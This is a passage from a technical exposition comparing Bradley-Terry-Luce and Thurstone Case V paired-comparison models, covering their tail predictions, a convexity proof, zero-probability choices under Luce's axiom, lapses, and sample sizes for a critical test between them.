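| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 307,700 | 306,200 | 1.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.954 | 58,800 | 46,200 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 12,200 | 5,190 | 2.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.99990 | 0.999998 | 102 | 1.6 | 62 |

The two predicted probabilities differ most in the second row, by 0.013, and by only 0.0001 in the last, while the ratio of the upset rates keeps growing. The last row can be ignored when forecasting most choices correctly is the goal, but it matters a great deal for estimating how often a rare choice will occur.

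The ratio grows because two equal steps always double the log-odds in BTL but multiply them by an increasing factor in Case V: 2.02, 2.18, 2.39 and 2.90 in the four rows. This factor approaches 4 as the given preferences become stronger, because the log-odds in Case V become roughly proportional to the square of the difference, and doubling the difference quadruples its square.

The triples function in Dawkins's threshold model gives an upset rate of 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 for the last row, or 200 per million. This is twice the BTL figure, and the ratio stays close to two for stronger preferences because the upset rates in both models fall exponentially. The ratio of either model's upset rate to that of Case V grows without limit as preferences become stronger.

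Case V also magnifies errors in the given probabilities more than BTL does. If both probabilities are 0.98 instead of 0.99, the BTL prediction rises about fourfold, from 102 to 416 upsets per million, while the Case V prediction rises about twelvefold, from 1.6 to 20. An error of one percentage point in each input is easy to make, but in this example it changes the predictions less than the choice of model does.

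The two models disagree greatly when two large differences are added together, but much less when one of the two preferences is slight. If A is preferred to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.99, BTL predicts that C will be chosen over A 6,700 times per million, and Case V predicts 4,900.

### Why Case V predicts the stronger preference

In every row of the table, Case V gives the higher p(a,c). This holds whenever both given probabilities exceed one half, and the proof rests on the shape of one function, the log-odds of the normal curve:

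g(x) = ln[ N(x) / (1 − N(x)) ].

van Zwet (1964), in *Convex Transformations of Random Variables*, states that g is convex for x ≥ 0, meaning that its slope never decreases there, and remarks that repeated differentiation shows it easily. The steps are as follows. The first derivative is

g′(x) = φ(x) / [N(x)(1 − N(x))],

which is always positive. Differentiating again shows that g″(x) has the same sign as

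k(x) = φ(x)(2N(x) − 1) − xN(x)(1 − N(x)).

So it is enough to show that k(x) is positive for every positive x. Most terms cancel in its derivative, which leaves

k′(x) = 2φ(x)² − N(x)(1 − N(x)),

and one more differentiation gives

k″(x) = φ(x)[2N(x) − 1 − 4xφ(x)].

The expression in square brackets is zero at x = 0. Its derivative is φ(x)(4x² − 2), so it falls until x = 1/√2 and then rises towards one. It is therefore negative at first and positive later, so k′ falls and then rises. At x = 0, k′ equals 1/π − 1/4, or about 0.068, and for large x it approaches zero. Since k′ is rising by then, it must approach zero from below. So k′ is positive up to some point and negative after it. This means that k starts at zero, rises, and then falls back towards zero without reaching it, so it is positive for all x > 0. Hence g is strictly convex for positive x.

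As a quick numerical check, the cubic formula of Bowling and colleagues approximates g(x) as 1.5976x + 0.07056x³ over the range where it is accurate. The positive cubic term makes the curve bend upwards.

It remains to connect the shape of g to the third probability. Let x = N⁻¹(p(a,b)) and y = N⁻¹(p(b,c)), both positive. Case V adds the normal differences first, so its log-odds for a over c are g(x + y). BTL adds the log-odds of the two steps, which gives g(x) + g(y). Because g is strictly convex and g(0) = 0, its graph between 0 and x + y lies below the straight line joining the endpoints:

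g(x) < [x/(x + y)] g(x + y) and g(y) < [y/(x + y)] g(x + y).

Adding the two inequalities gives g(x) + g(y) < g(x + y). Case V therefore predicts the higher log-odds, and so the higher p(a,c). If one of the given probabilities is one half, the corresponding difference is zero and the two predictions are the same. If both are below one half, the same argument with the objects in reverse order shows that Case V again gives the more extreme prediction.

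The inequality reverses when the unknown comparison lies inside the range of the known ones. Suppose a is preferred to c with probability 0.99 and b lies exactly halfway between them. The probability that a is preferred to b is 0.909 under BTL and 0.878 under Case V. The upset rates differ by a factor of 1.3, far less than the factor of 62 from adding two preferences of 0.99.

The conclusion about the tails doesn't depend on the choice of units either. Van Zwet introduced an ordering of symmetric distributions in which one has heavier tails than another if a function like g, convex above the centre and concave below it, turns the second into the first. By this definition the logistic has heavier tails than the normal, and stretching or shifting either distribution doesn't change that. The logistic therefore has a higher kurtosis, a standard measure of how much extreme values contribute to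 a distribution. Bowling and colleagues give it as 4.2 for the logistic and 3 for the normal.

### Systems that satisfy both models

The same inequality implies that no system with more than two distinct scale values is both BTL and Case V, which answers the open problem of Suppes and Zinnes. Suppose a system fitting both models had three objects with different Case V scale values, s(a) > s(b) > s(c). Then p(a,b) and p(b,c) would both exceed one half. The two triples functions would have to give the same p(a,c), but the Case V value is always strictly higher.

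Conversely, both models can represent any system with two groups. If an upper object is preferred to a lower one with probability q, Case V assigns the upper group the scale value N⁻¹(q) and the lower group zero, and BTL assigns them the strengths q/(1 − q) and 1.

A judge who strictly ranks even three drinks must therefore violate at least one of the models. The violation may be hard to detect, because the two predictions for coffee over cocoa differ by only half a percentage point.

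### Slight steps and long extrapolations

Practitioners report that the two models give similar results in ordinary use. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes their estimates and predicted winning probabilities as nearly identical. The statistical software package offers only the Bradley-Terry family, partly because of this similarity and partly because that family is widely used, has many extensions and is easier to compute. Hamilton and colleagues also judge the models to be similar, and the first rows of the two tables support this.

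BTL and Case V can make very different predictions even if every recorded preference is slight. If eleven objects are in a row and each is preferred to the next with probability 0.6, BTL predicts that the last will be chosen over the first 1 time in 59, and Case V predicts 1 in 177. With 21 such objects, the predictions are 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 4.9 million. The two models would still agree closely on any pair a few places apart. The disagreement comes entirely from adding up twenty small differences and converting the total to a probability using the tail of each model's curve. A reward model can extrapolate in the same way when it computes a large reward gap between two responses that nobody has compared.

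Before relying on a prediction, a user can measure this dependence by fitting both models to the same data and comparing the upset rates they imply for the pair in question. The choice of link function hardly matters for that pair if the rates are close. If they differ by a factor of sixty, the prediction depends mostly on the assumed shape of the noise, and the best remedy is to ask people to compare the two objects directly, although observing even one upset may take very many answers.

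## Deciding whether a preference probability may be zero or one

An upset that nobody has observed may be rare or impossible. BTL and Case V allow only the first possibility, because neither link function reaches one at a finite difference (or, in a reward model, at a finite reward gap). Yellott, like Suppes and Zinnes, excludes probabilities of zero and one from the start, and explains that all the models he considers imply this restriction. The restriction follows from the models, so it doesn't settle how people choose.

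Horan observes in *Extended Luce Rules* that records of consumer purchases or international trade almost always include options that nobody chose, and that finer-grained data contain more of them. Choosers may have ignored those options, in which case their probability really is zero, or the sample may be too small to catch a rare choice, a possibility that Luce raised. How to fit a model to such unanimous choices is a separate problem from whether the model should allow probabilities of zero or one.

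### Putting a zero into the standard formulas

In BTL, an option with zero strength loses with probability one to any option with positive strength, as in Alice's choices among wine, beer and soda. Two options with zero strength can't be compared, because the formula gives 0/0. Suppes and Zinnes reject even a single option with zero strength, because they set p(a,a), the probability for an option paired with itself, to one half, and the formula gives 0/0 for that pair as well.

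The obvious way to allow probabilities of zero or one in Thurstone's models is to remove the noise. If the common variance in Case V is zero, the object with the higher mean always wins, and the model no longer describes variable choice. In Case III, only some of the variances need to be zero, so the model can represent Alice, who always chooses wine over soda but wavers between wine and beer and between beer and soda. If wine, beer and soda have means of 2, 1 and 0, and only beer fluctuates, with a variance of one, Alice chooses wine over beer and beer over soda with probability N(1), or 0.84, and wine over soda with certainty.

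The repair fails with a fourth drink. Suppose cider is added between beer and soda, so that Alice's order is wine, beer, cider, soda. She always chooses wine over cider and beer over soda, but wavers between neighbours in the order. If the fluctuations are independent, she can always choose one drink over another only if both have zero variance. All four drinks must therefore have zero variance, but then Alice could not waver between wine and beer.

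### Certainty as a limit

A defender of the standard models can answer that they do not need to reach a probability of exactly one. Both models allow probabilities as close to one as anyone likes, and no experiment can distinguish a close enough probability from one itself. Ruling out an upset rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, for example, would take about three million answers without a single upset.

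This answer is right for one pair on its own, but the models also tie that pair's probability to those of other pairs. Suppose Alice chooses wine over beer with probability 0.8 and beer over soda with probability 0.8. BTL multiplies the odds, 4 × 4 = 16, and predicts that she will choose soda over wine once in 17 choices. To reduce that to one in a million, at least one of the two preferences would need odds of about 1,000. Case V requires less extreme probabilities, but if the two were equal, each would still have to be about 0.991.

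Letting the differences go to infinity doesn't help Alice either. When some ratios of strengths grow without bound while others stay finite, the objects separate into tiers. Within a tier the BTL formula still holds, and an object from a higher tier always beats one from a lower tier. Case V behaves the same way, with differences in place of ratios. Tiers solve the problem of 0/0, because objects that always lose to the top tier keep finite ratios among themselves. But if wine shares a tier with beer, and beer shares one with soda, then wine and soda are in the same tier and Alice must sometimes choose soda over wine. The limit can therefore describe a certain preference for any decent meal over any plate of gravel, but not certainty that builds up through a series of uncertain steps.

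### Luce's rule for options never chosen

Luce's choice axiom of 1959 has a second part, which many later statements omit, for sets in which someone never chooses one option over another. Its purpose becomes clear when the first part is applied to Alice. Let T contain wine, beer and soda. The first part requires

P(soda,T) = p(soda,wine) × P({soda,wine},T),

which is zero because she never takes soda over wine. It also requires

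P(soda,T) = p(soda,beer) × P({soda,beer},T).

One of the two factors on the right must therefore be zero, so either she never takes soda over beer, or she never takes soda or beer when wine is there. In the second case, P(beer,T) is zero. By the first part of the axiom, P(beer,T) equals p(beer,wine) times the probability that she takes beer or wine from T. That probability is one, so p(beer,wine) must be zero, which means she never takes beer over wine. But Alice wavers between soda and beer and between beer and wine, so her choices violate the first part of the axiom.

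Luce therefore limits the first part to sets in which every pairwise probability lies strictly between zero and one. Under the second part, if someone never chooses x over some other member of the set, x can be removed without changing the probability of any other choice. Alice's soda can be removed this way, so when offered all three drinks she chooses wine with probability 0.8 and beer with probability 0.2, the same as when offered only wine and beer.

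In *Threshold Luce Rules*, Horan (2018) recalls that critics thought Luce had dealt with zeros in a "distinctly artificial manner", a phrase from a 1965 work by Luce himself and Patrick Suppes. The criticism has some merit. Soda has a one-in-five chance of being chosen over beer, but no chance once wine is also on offer. The axiom was attractive because it kept the odds between two options the same whatever else was on offer, and this now holds only among options that remain after the deletions.

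Neither part of the axiom restricts the probabilities in an experiment that offers only pairs. Under the second part, if Alice never takes soda over wine, soda can be deleted, which leaves wine, and she chooses it with probability one, as was already known. Luce added a condition that does restrict pairs, which Horan calls Luce transitivity. Under this condition, if p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least one half, and one of them is exactly one, then p(a,c) is one. This excludes some of the systems that zero variances would allow. In Case III, suppose a, b and c have means of 1, 0 and −1, and only c varies, with a variance of one. Then a always beats b, and b beats c with probability 0.84, but a beats c with probability 0.977, whereas Luce transitivity requires a probability of one.

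### Thresholds and just-noticeable differences

Three years before he published the choice axiom, Luce published a theory of just-noticeable differences, in which a person can't tell two things apart unless their values differ by enough. Horan's threshold Luce rule joins the two theories. Each option x has a strength v(x) and an interval of values that contains v(x). The chooser first discards every option whose interval lies entirely below that of another option on offer. She then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their strengths. Neither end of a stronger option's interval may be below the corresponding end of a weaker option's interval.

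Horan argues for combining the two theories because each is weak where the other is strong. The theory of just-noticeable differences makes no prediction about a choice between two options that the person can't distinguish. Luce's rule does, but it also gives a very bad option a positive chance of being chosen over an excellent one. Horan proves that a set of choice probabilities fits a threshold Luce rule if and only if it satisfies the complete choice axiom and Luce transitivity, both of which were in Luce's 1959 book. This answers the charge of artificiality well, because the rule for zeros describes a chooser who discards clearly inferior options and then chooses probabilistically among the rest.

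In the simplest version, the interval for x runs from v(x) to (1 + α)v(x) for some fixed α. The chooser then discards an option if a rival has more than 1 + α times its strength. With α = 8, BTL holds for pairs with odds up to 9, and beyond that the preference is certain. This fits Alice, because her odds of wine over soda would be 16. But the preference probability jumps from 0.9 to 1, with no values in between. A larger α makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it. If the intervals have different relative widths, the jump comes at different odds for different objects. If reliable estimates of preference probabilities were spread smoothly through 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, they would be evidence against a fixed threshold with α = 8. In any case, a chooser's wavering would more naturally fade than stop abruptly.

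### Noise with a limit

A preference probability can also rise gradually to one as an object's lead over its rival grows. This happens if the noise has limits on both sides, because an object that is far enough ahead will then win even when its own momentary value is at its lowest and its rival's is at its highest. A triangular distribution has such limits. Thurstone did not regard the normal distribution as final, and in a 1927 passage that Yellott quotes, he suggested trying "triangular and other forms".

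The easiest case to compute has discriminal processes that are independent and uniform over an interval of length one. The difference between two of them has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1. If a leads b by d, where d lies between 0 and 1, the upset rate is the area of the small triangle beyond d:

p(b,a) = (1 − d)²/2.

When d is 1 or more, the upset rate is zero. Solving for d gives d = 1 − √(2p(b,a)), and adding the differences for a over b and b over c gives a rule for the third pair:

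p(c,a) = ½[√(2p(b,a)) + √(2p(c,b)) − 1]²,

or zero if the expression in brackets is negative. Two steps of 0.8 have differences of 0.368 each, which sum to 0.735 and give a preference probability of 0.965. Two steps of 0.9 have differences of 0.553 each. Their sum is 1.106, so a beats c with certainty.

| p(a,b) and p(b,c) | BTL | Case V | Uniform noise | Threshold Luce rule, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
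| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.689 | 0.692 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.845 |
| 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.965 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |

With uniform noise, if A is preferred to B and B to C, each with probability 0.875 or more, then A is certain to be preferred to C. A long enough series of slight preferences also leads to certainty. Suppose eleven objects are in a row, each preferred to the next with probability 0.6. Under BTL and Case V, the last has a small chance of beating the first. With uniform noise it has none, because the ten scale differences of 0.106 add up to more than one, the point at which preference becomes certain. A single genuine upset would refute this prediction, whereas refuting a small positive upset rate would take many comparisons.

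Yellott calls models with bounded noise "intriguing" but awkward and leaves them out of his general theory. One awkward feature is that two pairs' probabilities no longer determine the third pair's when one of them is one. If a certainly beats b, a is at least 1 ahead of b, but the difference could be 1.1 or 50. Suppose b beats c with probability 0.2, so c is 0.368 ahead of b. Then we know only that a beats c with probability at least 0.932.

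Yellott can leave this out because he wants to know which noise distributions reproduce the choice axiom, and no bounded distribution does. His proof uses the argument about duplicate drinks. Suppose coffee leads tea by 0.3 under uniform noise, so that a judge offered one cup of each chooses coffee with probability 0.755. With ten cups of each, the best coffee and the best tea are both probably near their upper limits, and the probability of choosing coffee rises to about 0.988. It approaches one as the number of cups grows, but the choice axiom requires it to stay at 0.755. Case V also fails this requirement, and many people still use it. For someone who only compares pairs, Yellott's result is no reason to avoid bounded noise. A better reason is that the point where certainty begins depends entirely on the assumed shape of the noise, and no one has independent evidence about that shape.

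### When one option is worse in every respect

The strongest case for allowing probabilities of zero or one comes from dominance. In Luce's own examples, which Horan reports in *Extended Luce Rules*, one gamble offers a smaller chance of the same prize than another, or one bundle contains less of every good than another. Hardly anyone would hesitate between such options, even if they were close in value.

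If someone takes $50 in cash over a concert ticket with probability 0.6, and never takes $50 over $51, Luce transitivity requires that she always take $51 over the ticket. The extra dollar would then turn a slight preference into a certain one, which is absurd. Bounded noise has the same consequence. BTL avoids it, but implies that she would often take $50 over $51. If the extra dollar raises the probability of taking cash over the ticket from 0.60 to 0.61, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.56. Under BTL, the odds of taking $51 over $50 must be the ratio of the two, 1.04, so she would take the $50 about 49 times in a hundred.

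Any model with one scale and one link function faces this dilemma, because it can produce certainty only from a large difference. Here the difference is small and the preference is still certain, probably because whatever makes her want cash more or less at a given moment affects both sums equally. In the complete form of Thurstone's law, the variance of the difference between two objects with equal dispersions is 2σ²(1 − r), which goes to zero as the correlation r approaches one. So if the correlation is near one between the two sums and zero between either sum and the ticket, the choice between the sums is certain, while the choice between either sum and the ticket remains uncertain. Case V can't produce this result because it has the same correlation for every pair.

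Economists have worked out the same idea for gambles. Suppose one gamble pays a prize x with probability 0.50, another pays it with probability 0.45, and both otherwise pay nothing. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares two ways of adding randomness to expected utility, the theory that people value a gamble by the average utility of its prizes. The first adds separate noise to the value of each gamble. If the utility of the prize is u, the probability of choosing the better gamble is F(0.05u), which is close to one half when u is small relative to the noise. The second makes the utility of the prize itself random, so the two gambles are worth 0.50(u + ε) and 0.45(u + ε), with the same ε in both. The better gamble is then worth more whenever the prize has positive utility, so random utility of this kind always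 satisfies dominance, while separate noise can violate it.

In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) tested both ideas in an experiment where participants answered every problem twice. Violations of dominance were much rarer than the model with added noise predicted, but the recorded rate was not zero, and the model with random preferences could not account for the few that occurred.

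There are also gambles for which the argument from dominance fails badly. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, offered people these two:

| | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $6 (5%) | $91 (3%) | $99 (92%) |
| Second gamble | $6 (2%) | $8 (3%) | $99 (95%) |

The second gamble is the first with three of its five $6 chances raised to $8 and all three of its $91 chances raised to $99, so it is better. Yet most people chose the first. A model that gives dominated options zero probability would be badly wrong here. A model that adds separate noise to each gamble's expected utility also fails, because it always gives the better gamble at least an even chance of being chosen. Dominance can therefore justify a probability of zero or one only when people can see it.

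Extended Luce rules, which include threshold rules, can treat visible dominance separately from the scale. The chooser first selects some of the available options by any fixed rule, then applies Luce's formula to them. For example, the rule might exclude any sum of money when a larger one is available. The strengths of $51 and $50 can then differ by 4%, as their record against the ticket suggests, and a chooser offered both will still certainly take the $51. Echenique and Saito's general Luce model is an extended Luce rule.

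With this freedom, the choice axiom alone doesn't guarantee an extended Luce rule. If we add a second ticket that includes a free drink, there are two certain preferences, $51 over $50 and the better ticket over the plain one, while all four comparisons of cash with a ticket are uncertain. A threshold rule can't represent this pattern. If the interval for $51 lies above that for $50, and the interval for the better ticket lies above that for the plain one, then whichever of the two winners has the higher lower end lies above both losers, which makes one of the comparisons of cash with a ticket certain. An extended rule can represent the pattern, but only if the odds multiply to one around the circle from $51 to the better ticket, to $50, to the plain ticket and back to $51. The choice axiom doesn't guarantee this, because any three of the four options include a certain pair. Horan therefore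 adds the condition for circles of four as a separate axiom, and proves that the two axioms together are enough for an extended Luce rule when there are finitely many options.

### Lapses

People sometimes press the wrong button, misread a question or stop paying attention. A lapse is an answer given at random, whatever the scale values, and the lapse rate λ is the share of such answers. If p(a,b) now stands for the preference probability in attentive answers, and a lapsing chooser picks either option with equal probability, the chance of recording a choice of a is

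(1 − λ)p(a,b) + λ/2.

With a lapse rate of 2%, the recorded probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. Someone who never wavers between $50 and $51 will still appear to take the $50 once in a hundred choices. Adding lapses to a random preference model reconciles the findings of Loomes and Sugden, because a few lapses can produce the few violations that the model otherwise lacks. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) estimated combinations of this kind in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, calling the lapses "trembles". Lapses can't be the only source of variation, because they would then give every pair of unequal objects the same recorded probability, and Loomes and Sugden found that a model with only a constant error rate generally performed poorly.

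An occasional upset may be a lapse, so it doesn't refute a preference probability of one. For the same reason, a recorded probability below one doesn't support BTL. Suppose a always beats b, b always beats c and a always beats c, except that the choice is random on the 2% of trials with a lapse. All three recorded probabilities are then 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. BTL's multiplication condition requires odds of 9,801 to 1 for a over c, so the recorded answers violate BTL even though tiers would describe the attentive answers perfectly.

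Lapses also hide most of the difference between the models near certainty. If A is chosen over B with probability 0.99, and B over C with probability 0.99, BTL predicts that C will be chosen over A 62 times as often as Case V predicts. With a lapse rate of 2%, the predicted rates of recorded choices of C become about 10,100 and 10,002 per million, a difference of one percent. The lapse rate has to be estimated from other data, and is best estimated from pairs in which one option is obviously dominant, provided that the experimenter randomises which option appears on which side. Otherwise a chooser who always presses the left button during lapses will not pick each option equally often.

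Whether to allow certainty then depends on why nobody takes the weaker option. If the two objects are just far apart, an ordinary link function with a lapse rate usually describes the answers as well as a bounded one does, and it still allows a genuine upset. If one option visibly dominates the other, certainty is a sensible assumption about attentive choosers, but it should come from a separate rule or from shared noise, because forcing it into the scale distorts the comparisons with everything else. Evidence for certainty on the scale itself would have to look like Alice's choices, with two uncertain steps and no more upsets across both of them than lapses would produce. A few hundred answers may be enough to show this. If the preference probability is 0.8 at each step, then in 300 comparisons of the two end options BTL predicts about 18 upsets, Case V about 14 and uniform noise about 10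 or 11, while a certain preference with a 2% lapse rate predicts three.

### Measuring distances across certain pairs

A model that allows certainty loses information about how far apart the options are. A certain preference shows only that the difference is at least 1 under uniform noise, or that the ratio of strengths is above 9 under a threshold rule with α = 8. If every preference in a system is certain, the data give only a ranking, since any scale with that order and wide enough gaps between neighbours fits equally well.

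When direct choices between two objects are unanimous, uncertain comparisons with other objects can still determine the ratio of their strengths. Alice always chooses wine over soda, which gives no finite odds, but her odds are 4 to 1 for wine over beer and 4 to 1 for beer over soda. Under a threshold Luce rule, wine is therefore 16 times as strong as soda. In general, the strength ratio of two objects is the product of the odds along any chain of uncertain comparisons that joins them. Horan calls such objects linked, and he proves that the strengths are unique up to a single multiplier only if every pair is linked.

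The figure of 16 never appears in a direct choice between wine and soda, but a second chain of choices can test it. If Alice takes wine over cider with probability 0.9, the odds are 9, so the odds of cider over soda must be 16/9, which is a probability of 0.64. With any other probability, the two chains would give different distances between wine and soda, and no assignment of strengths could fit both.

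If no chain links two options, the distance between them is undefined. Suppose wine beats cider with odds of 3, soda beats milk with odds of 2, and either alcoholic drink always beats either soft one. Strengths of 3 and 1 for wine and cider are equally compatible with strengths of 0.2 and 0.1 for soda and milk, or with 0.002 and 0.001. More answers about the same four drinks won't determine the distance. The experimenter has to find a fifth drink that sometimes loses to soda or milk and sometimes beats wine or cider, or a series of drinks that leads from one group to the other.

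Luce assumed that such a series exists whenever someone never chooses y over x. The series must be finite and lead up from y to x, and each object in it must have some chance of being chosen over the next, but at most an even chance. He thought this assumption reasonable for objects that differ in minor ways. It resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never makes a noticeable difference but removing enough grains does. Horan points out that the assumption also has substantive consequences. For example, it excludes tiers, because no series of uncertain comparisons leads from one tier to another.

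The spacing of the intermediate objects affects how precisely a chain measures the distance. Suppose an experimenter divides a fixed number of answers equally among the steps of a chain, and BTL holds for each step. The log-odds estimated from n answers with preference probability p have a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). Very small steps are inefficient because the errors from many steps add up, and very large ones because people choose the less preferred object too rarely to estimate the log-odds well. For a long distance, the total variance is smallest when each step is about 2.4 units of log-odds, a preference probability of about 0.92. Steps with a preference probability of 0.99 would need roughly twice as many answers for the same precision, and steps with a probability of 0.6 would need about eleven times as many.

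## Designing a critical test between the models

Two theories of choice are equivalent for a given kind of experiment if no possible result would let us reject one and keep the other. Yellott credits the precise definition to Luce and Suppes and to Burke and Zinnes (1965), in *A paired comparison of pair comparisons*. Each theory admits some sets of choice probabilities and excludes the rest, and equivalent theories admit the same sets. A critical test is an experiment that can produce a result that one theory admits and the other excludes.

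Three objects are enough in principle to distinguish BTL from Case V, since no system with three different scale values fits both. The test is difficult in practice because the experimenter sees only frequencies, and the two models' predictions are close together.

### Three pairs and two predictions

The experimenter first needs three objects, a, b and c, for which people choose a over b, and b over c, about nine times in ten. A pilot study can find them, but the experimenter should then discard its answers, because objects picked for a frequency near 0.9 in a small sample often reached it partly by luck. The main experiment presents all three pairs in a random order. The experimenter puts the observed frequencies for a with b and b with c into each model's triples function, then compares both predictions with the observed frequency for a with c.

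If both adjacent preferences are exactly 0.9, BTL predicts 12.2 upsets per thousand trials with the outer pair and Case V predicts 5.2. In 1,550 trials, that makes about 19 choices of c under BTL and 8 under Case V. If the experimenter tests each model at the two-sided 5% level, the possible results are:

| Choices of c in 1,550 trials | BTL | Case V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | reject | reject |
| 3 to 10 | reject | keep |
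| 11 to 14 | keep | keep |
| 15 to 28 | keep | reject |
| 29 or more | reject | reject |

The test can therefore reject both models, and rejecting one doesn't confirm the other.

### How many answers the test needs

The figure of 1,550 comes from the standard formula for testing a proportion,

n = [1.96√(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.84√(q₁(1 − q₁))]² / (q₀ − q₁)²,

where q₀ is the upset rate predicted by the model under test and q₁ is the rate predicted by its rival. The number 1.96 sets the two-sided 5% level, and 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of rejecting the tested model if the rival is true. With q₀ = 0.0122 for BTL and q₁ = 0.0052 for Case V, n is about 1,550. Testing Case V against BTL takes only about 1,110 trials, because a lower upset rate has a smaller sampling error. An experimenter who doesn't know which model is wrong needs the larger number.

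The next table repeats the calculation for other adjacent preferences, again taking them as known exactly and BTL as the model under test.

| Both adjacent preferences | Trials needed with the outer pair | Upsets expected, BTL | Upsets expected, Case V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 735,000 | 226,200 | 225,000 |
| 0.7 | 15,700 | 2,436 | 2,310 |
| 0.8 | 2,540 | 149 | 117 |
| 0.9 | 1,550 | 19 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 2,900 | 8 | 1.5 |
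| 0.99 | 36,200 | 3.7 | 0.06 |

The test needs the fewest trials, about 1,500, when the adjacent preferences are near 0.88. At lower preferences, upsets are common but the models predict nearly the same number of them. The cubic approximation to the Case V log-odds is 1.60x + 0.071x³. Its linear term adds up along a chain exactly as log-odds do in BTL, so after two equal steps of x the models' log-odds differ by only 6 × 0.071x³, or about 0.42x³. Halving the step divides this difference by eight, and the number of trials needed rises with the inverse square of the difference. Lowering the adjacent preferences from 0.7 to 0.6 roughly halves the step and multiplies the trials by 47.

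With stronger preferences, upsets are very rare under both models, but their predicted rates differ by a large factor. At 0.99, the counts are too small for the formula to be reliable, so the last row uses a direct calculation instead. Case V predicts practically no upsets, but observing none is evidence against BTL only after enough trials to make that result unlikely under BTL. Over 36,200 trials, BTL predicts an average of 3.7 upsets and a 2.5% chance of none.

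In a real experiment, the adjacent preferences must also be estimated. If each adjacent pair receives m answers at a preference probability of 0.9, the log-odds that BTL predicts for the outer pair have a variance of 2/(0.09m). With equal numbers of answers for all three pairs, this uncertainty raises the requirement from 1,550 to about 2,080 per pair, or 6,200 in total. It is more efficient to collect about 2,800 answers for the outer pair and 1,160 for each adjacent pair, or about 5,150 in total. At five seconds per answer, one judge would need about seven hours. Bower (1960) had already concluded in *Response Strengths and Choice Probability*, without doing this calculation, that choosing between the theories would take thousands of observations on each pair.

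### Other causes of the same difference

A gap of seven upsets per thousand is so small that many ordinary experimental flaws, most obviously lapses, could produce or hide it. Suppose a chooser follows Case V when attentive but lapses on 1.6% of trials. Recorded frequencies of 0.9 for the adjacent pairs then correspond to attentive preferences of about 0.907, and the recorded upset rate for the outer pair is 12.2 per thousand, which is the rate BTL predicts. To rule out a lapse rate that high with 97.5% confidence, the experimenter would need about 460 answers, with no upsets, on pairs where one option is obviously better.

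This check assumes that people lapse equally often on every pair. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) reviews studies by Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues that instead allow each pair of gambles its own error rate, with estimates ranging from a few percent to more than 20%. If error rates can differ this much, three of them will fit any three frequencies, so a test based on three objects has no degrees of freedom left.

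Unequal variances can also imitate BTL. If the fluctuations are normal and independent, but the middle object b has a standard deviation 26% smaller than that of a and c, adjacent preferences of 0.9 again lead to 12.2 upsets per thousand between a and c. Three objects are too few to distinguish this explanation from the logistic link function, but with five it begins to be possible, because they supply ten preference probabilities and Case III has eight unknowns. Frederick Mosteller, a statistician who developed much of the method for fitting Case V, wrote a separate article on the effect of a single aberrant standard deviation.

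Pooling the answers of different judges mixes strong preferences with weak ones. Suppose every judge follows Case V, and half have adjacent preferences of 0.84 while the other half have 0.96, for an average of 0.9. Their upset rates for the outer pair are about 23.4 and 0.2 per thousand. The average is 11.8, almost the same as BTL predicts for a single judge with adjacent preferences of 0.9. With BTL judges instead, the same mixture averages 18.4 per thousand, so the test would often reject BTL even though every judge follows it. Computing the predictions separately for each judge avoids this problem, but requires each judge to answer thousands of questions.

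Over seven hours, a judge will probably get better at telling the objects apart. If the experimenter tests all the adjacent pairs before the outer pair, practice makes upsets in the outer pair rarer than the adjacent answers imply. For a BTL chooser, a 20% increase in every difference of scale values would reduce the upset rate from 12.2 to 5.1 per thousand, very close to the Case V prediction. Mixing the pairs throughout removes this bias but still combines early, weaker preferences with later, stronger ones, which has the same effect as pooling judges. It is therefore safer to train judges until their performance stops improving and keep only the later answers.

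The sample-size formula also assumes independent answers. A judge who remembers choosing coffee over cocoa, and repeats the choice to be consistent, provides less information than independent answers would. Suppose 155 people each judge the outer pair ten times, and the correlation between any two answers from the same person is 0.1. The variance of the overall frequency is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as with independent answers, so the experiment needs about 2,900 answers instead of 1,550.

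*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* recommends separating all the pairs of interest with unrelated comparisons, called decoys. Decoys make earlier answers harder to remember, and they justify a much simpler statistical model in which the answers are independent. Five gambles make ten pairs, and a full description of how a person's ten answers vary together needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 free parameters, compared with ten if the answers are independent. Cattelan reviews models that explicitly include dependence between answers and considers them more realistic.

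### Offering more than two options

When the experimenter offers three options at once, the two models can differ much more. In the drinks example, preferences of 0.60 for coffee over tea and 0.75 for tea over cocoa lead to predictions of 0.818 and 0.823 for coffee over cocoa. Telling those apart would take about 45,000 trials. If the judge may choose among all three drinks, Luce's axiom gives cocoa a probability of 0.118. Case V with independent noise of variance one gives

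P(cocoa) = ∫ φ(z) N(z − 0.954) N(z − 1.312) dz = 0.093,

where z is cocoa's own noise and the two N's are the probabilities that tea and coffee stay below cocoa. (The offsets are √2 times the Case V differences of 0.674 and 0.928, because the difference between two such noises has a variance of two.) About 1,250 choices are enough to tell 0.118 from 0.093.

The gap is wider because a choice among three objects depends on the shape of each object's own noise, not only on the distribution of differences. The double exponential has a long right tail, which gives a weak option a better chance of a momentary value high enough to beat both rivals.

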